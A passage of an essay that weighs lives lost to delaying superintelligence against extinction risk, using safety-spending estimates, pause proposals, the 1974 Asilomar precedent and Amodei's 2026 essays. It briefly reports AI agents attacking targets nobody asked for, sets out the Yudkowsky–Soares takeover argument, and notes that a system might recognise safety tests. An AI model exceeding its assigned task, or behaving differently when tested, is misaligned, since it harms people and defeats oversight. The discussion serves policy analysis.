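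However, the heuristic counts the same benefit twice if someone applies it after the lives are already in the sum. Suppose a different delay would cut the risk by a full percentage point. It would save 83 million present lives in expectation and lose 62 million, a net gain of 21 million. The 62 million already accounts for the technology's benefit, so someone who deducted something extra because the technology "deserves serious positive weight" could reject a delay that saves lives even on the person-affecting view.

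MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a similar mistake. Some critics reject their method because it might require people to give large sums to the poor, which seems too demanding. But anyone who finds such a duty too demanding should already have lowered their credence in theories that impose it, so using the same intuition against the method gives that intuition too much weight. Seating 60 delegates in a parliament for people alive today and then adding 20 more for the benefit heuristic would be an equivalent error, because it would count the same lives twice.

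## What would an AI policy that counts both look like?

People who want superintelligence soon and people who would wait decades disagree about how much time to spend on safety, but they have much less reason to disagree about funding safety research. That funding doesn't postpone any cures, so a government can reduce the risk a good deal before it has to decide whose lives count or how fast to go.

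### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At that rate, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

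They propose precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would lower the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today, and both amounts are more than the precautions would cost.

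The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly as a low bar, because the package has to prevent a catastrophe in only one of a thousand possible worlds that fit the present evidence. With their most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. If they also use a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

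Of the $320 billion itemised in the package, at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. About $300 billion would go to pandemic measures, including prototype vaccines and a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water. The pandemic measures would be worth buying on their own. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost. By the same arithmetic, lowering the ten-year risk by less than 0.002 percentage points would be enough to justify the AI spending.

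*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) arrives at much larger sums for AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much risk the money removes. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% would be around $300 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion in Shulman and Thornley's package.

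Jones also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a rich country can bear such a cost, though people still argue about whether all of it was worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner go further, finding that a planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove even a risk of around 1%. The very high value they place on a year of life probably inflates that number.

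These are estimates of what safety is worth, but nobody knows how much of it money can buy. Probably only a few thousand people work on AI safety, so $300 billion would come to tens of millions of dollars for each of them. A sensible government would increase its spending in steps and check what each step achieved.

Still, spending is much easier to justify than delay. At $10 million a life, and counting only Americans, $300 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 0.009 percentage points. By the earlier estimates, a year's delay must lower that risk by between 0.016 and 0.55 points to save lives on balance, depending on how much AI would advance medicine.

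Shulman and Thornley also think voters would accept spending on this scale, but not a policy built on the value of future generations. That policy would mean higher taxes, less medical care and very cautious regulation, which could deprive people alive today of cures. They argue that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. This may be true of pandemics, where people know what to buy, but it is less convincing for AI, because some safety work may need time, or access to a system that nobody has built yet.

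### Benefit and risk under each policy

| Policy | Effect on the benefit | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for safety research | Hardly any loss | Falls if there are good projects to fund |
| A fixed ceiling on launch risk | Delayed until the risk is below the ceiling, possibly for decades | Falls to the ceiling, if anyone can measure it |
| Release only with evidence of safety | Delayed for systems that fail | Falls as far as people can trust the tests |
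| A short pause once a dangerous system exists | Delayed by months or a few years | May fall quickly, if the developer can afford to stop |
| An international halt | Whatever only superintelligence could bring is lost while the halt lasts | Falls a great deal if everyone complies, though other dangers remain |
| Faster approval and delivery of medicines | Arrives sooner | Little change |

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed that existential risk from AI should be "negligible". Suppose that means one in 10,000, Britain's yearly limit for hazardous industries. If launching today would carry a 20% risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, reaching that level would take 72 years, and nearly everyone now over 30 would be dead by then. Reaching 1% would take 28 years, during which the UN projects more than two billion deaths. If safety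 work halved the remaining risk each year, the waits would be 11 years and just over four years.

So a very low ceiling makes sense for someone who gives weight to future generations or expects safety work to go fast. Among people alive today, it could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. A practical advantage of a fixed ceiling is that a developer cannot avoid it by promising more cures.

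Governments already make the release of medicines conditional on evidence. Bostrom thinks a similar rule for superintelligence might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough. Regulators can test a drug on a few thousand patients before millions take it, but nobody can try out a superintelligence on a small group first, so the evidence would have to come from tests that the system might recognise as tests.

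Governments can also bring the benefit forward by speeding up delivery. If scientists discover a treatment five years later but health services deliver it five years faster, patients in poor countries get it at the same time. The vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children, shows that faster delivery is possible. The United States approved a first version in 2000, but few poor countries had it for most of the next decade. Donors then promised $1.5 billion towards buying vaccines suited to poor countries. The United States approved an improved version in February 2010, and Nicaragua began giving it to babies that December.

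Faster approval is risky because a hasty regulator will let through more harmful drugs, but doctors can withdraw a bad drug. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to support quicker trials and better delivery, since these reduce the number of people who die during the delay.

### The pause of 1974

Biologists once stopped promising research because they thought it might be dangerous. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

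In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signers admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that waiting would delay or even end some worthwhile research. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

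In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. Later in the decade, researchers in a high-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. This was much safer for the mice than exposure to the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the rules as evidence like this came in.

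The rules hindered research enough that in 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene. But Genentech had bacteria making human insulin that same year, and the United States approved it in 1982. Diabetics were already using insulin from pigs and cattle, so few if any of them died because human insulin came a little later. Getting it a few months sooner would have helped little, and nobody had to give up the technology.

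James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it because the danger turned out to be slight. That judgment depends on experiments nobody had done in 1974. A better criticism of Asilomar as a model for AI is that stopping was unusually easy. Few laboratories could do the work, governments paid for most of it, and no company had yet invested billions. Researchers could also test the feared outcome on mice. The order of events does carry over to AI: a short stop, then permission that depended on precautions, then looser rules as the evidence improved.

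### Who stops, and for how long

In one of several AI pauses Bostrom describes, a company that is ahead of its rivals uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. It is also likely to be short, since he estimates that the leading companies are a few months ahead at most.

A government moratorium could last longer. Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to end on time if officials adopted it for practical reasons than if a mass movement against AI brought it about. National security exemptions could move AI development into the military.

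Governments could also agree on an international prohibition. A ban that inspectors could enforce everywhere would avoid the problem of military exemptions, but it could easily become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. Without such enforcement, AI development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom sees more hope for a modest agreement between the United States and China. If their projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems became feasible, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

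He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The campaign alone could cause some of them. People might stop listening to warnings if they ignored them and no catastrophe followed. The campaign could also alert governments to AI's strategic importance and intensify their rivalry, lead some supporters to violence, or unite the industry against safety researchers. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to try another when it mattered.

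Other failures come from bad design. Rules could add paperwork without reducing the danger. Work could move to less careful developers or into the military, and parties to a treaty could cheat or accuse each other of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ended, leaving people less time to adapt.

Even a pause that held could cause a recession and more conflict over a shrinking economy. It would leave the world exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce. Enforcing it could require something close to a police state. The pause might also never end, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who means to go in but finds the water too cold every time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may have its own reasons to delay the launch again.

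One critic replied that most of the list describes a failure to achieve a pause, which does not make going faster safer. He thought a pause might have been premature in 2023 but not in 2026. In his view, a proper pause would also cover chips and algorithms, and end when the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. He argued that the world economy managed without AGI before, and that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming tyrannies.

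His comparison with nuclear material works well for large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, but badly for algorithms. Stopping people from thinking of a more efficient way to train a model is far more intrusive than guarding uranium, so controlling algorithms too makes the worry about a police state more serious. Waiting for the whole world to agree could also take for ever.

The critic is right that the list isn't an argument for speed, because Bostrom gives no probabilities. But someone who campaigns for a pause has to account for the chance of getting a bad one. Suppose the launch risk is 20%, a good five-year pause would cut it by five percentage points, and a botched pause of the same length would raise it by two. As calculated earlier, a five-year delay has to cut the risk by about three points to justify the deaths that occur during it. So the campaign benefits people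 alive today only if the pause has at least a 70% chance of being a good one.

### The argument for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares do not see a halt as trading cures for safety. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose the goals the systems end up with. They say a superintelligence would pursue goals nobody chose, have no reason to keep people alive, and be able to win any conflict with them. An alignment method would have to work the first time on a system more powerful than any researchers had tested it on, and they think present methods have almost no chance of doing so.

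On this view, hurrying doesn't bring the cures any closer. If the people who hold it are right about the danger, the arithmetic supports them. At a launch risk of 99%, someone who dies of cancer while the world waits has lost only a 1% chance of rescue. A year's delay then loses about 600,000 expected lives instead of around 60 million, and is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of a safe launch by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Most of their disagreement with Bostrom's supporters is therefore about the launch risk, and both sides can value an extra thousand years of life equally.

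They would put the most powerful chips under international supervision, and nobody could own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more efficient algorithms, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data centre that broke the treaty.

Someone who thinks the launch risk is 10% will reasonably see this as an enormous sacrifice. The proposal could also cause nearly every problem on Bostrom's list that comes from strict enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a small chance of tyranny is better than near-certain death, which is true if the danger is as great as they think.

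### The argument for speed

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues the opposite in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He says that slowing AI will cause deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He believes that intelligence is the source of nearly all human progress and that more of it makes almost every problem easier to solve, including those technology creates. He considers caution about AI the latest in a long series of mistaken fears about new machines.

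Andreessen's manifesto is right that deaths caused by delay count. But if failing to save people is murder, launching a system with a known chance of killing them seems at least as bad. Andreessen avoids this comparison by treating the danger as imaginary.

Rivalry is a stronger argument for speed, and it holds even if the danger is real. Suppose one developer could launch with a 10% risk and a less careful rival with a 20% risk. If the careful developer stops and the rival launches a year later, people have waited an extra year for the cures and the risk has doubled. The argument fails if the rival would also slow down, or if the rival keeps going only because the careful developer is making progress.

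The US government has mostly emphasized AI's opportunities. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He mostly meant jobs, productivity and national strength. Those are good reasons to want AI, but they are weaker reasons to hurry than the medical ones, because a country can recover from a lost year of economic growth, while deaths are permanent.

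### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, one of the people who had promised the most from AI, asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. Even so, he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years earlier.

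He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. But he thought current models had become worth studying. His view is close to Bostrom's case for pausing late.

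A two-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it cuts extinction risk by about 1.5 percentage points, even if a safe launch would prevent every death. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%. If even half of that is extinction risk, a modest improvement in safety would be enough to justify the delay.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The US government refused to slow AI down, but its White House Accord on Super Intelligence backed measures similar to one of Amodei's proposals, to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee.

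Amodei set out possible legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build it first, it offered "great benefits", and he believed people could build it safely. He also objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, since the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He therefore considered how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

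Amodei suggested that for 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company should not be allowed to use it to improve later models. He also suggested that regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching progress on safety, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he did not propose specific levels. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

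*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these steps would delay AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The table adds the number of lives that would be lost to each delay, using the earlier range of 1.3 million to 46 million for a full year and assuming that cures are delayed by as much as AI is.

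| Step | Delay to the most capable AI | Expected lives lost to the delay | Cut in extinction risk that would always be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 400,000–19 million | 0.23 points |
| Waiting period of 14 days for every new model | About 4 weeks | 100,000–3.5 million | 0.04 points |
| Putting off one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | 7,000–380,000 | 0.005 points |

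If a year of safety work removes one percentage point of risk, four weeks removes about 0.08 points, twice the reduction needed to justify the 14-day wait even on the highest estimate of AI's medical benefits. These steps are therefore easy to justify, but they do little. The longest provides less than half of the shorter delay that Amodei had asked for in September.

Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September essay to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After the November essay, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50. His comparison leaves out any reason for the journey. An ambulance driver with a dying patient might reasonably keep going in light fog, though not if the edge could be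 a few metres ahead.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never really argues for his claim that AI will go well if everyone does their job. This matters because Amodei's reasons for not stopping include the belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If the right choices can't do that, the great benefits are much less likely to arrive, and they stop being a reason to continue.

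Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume research and go as slowly as he could without losing the race. For people alive today, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed roughly seven percentage points of risk, so it makes sense for someone who puts the risk at 20% or more, but for hardly anyone who puts it at 5%.

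Some politicians want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban gives no weight to the possible cures, but a small change in the wording would fix that. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and strong public support for building it. That would block a dangerous launch today just as firmly, and would still let people have the cures if researchers ever solved the safety problem.
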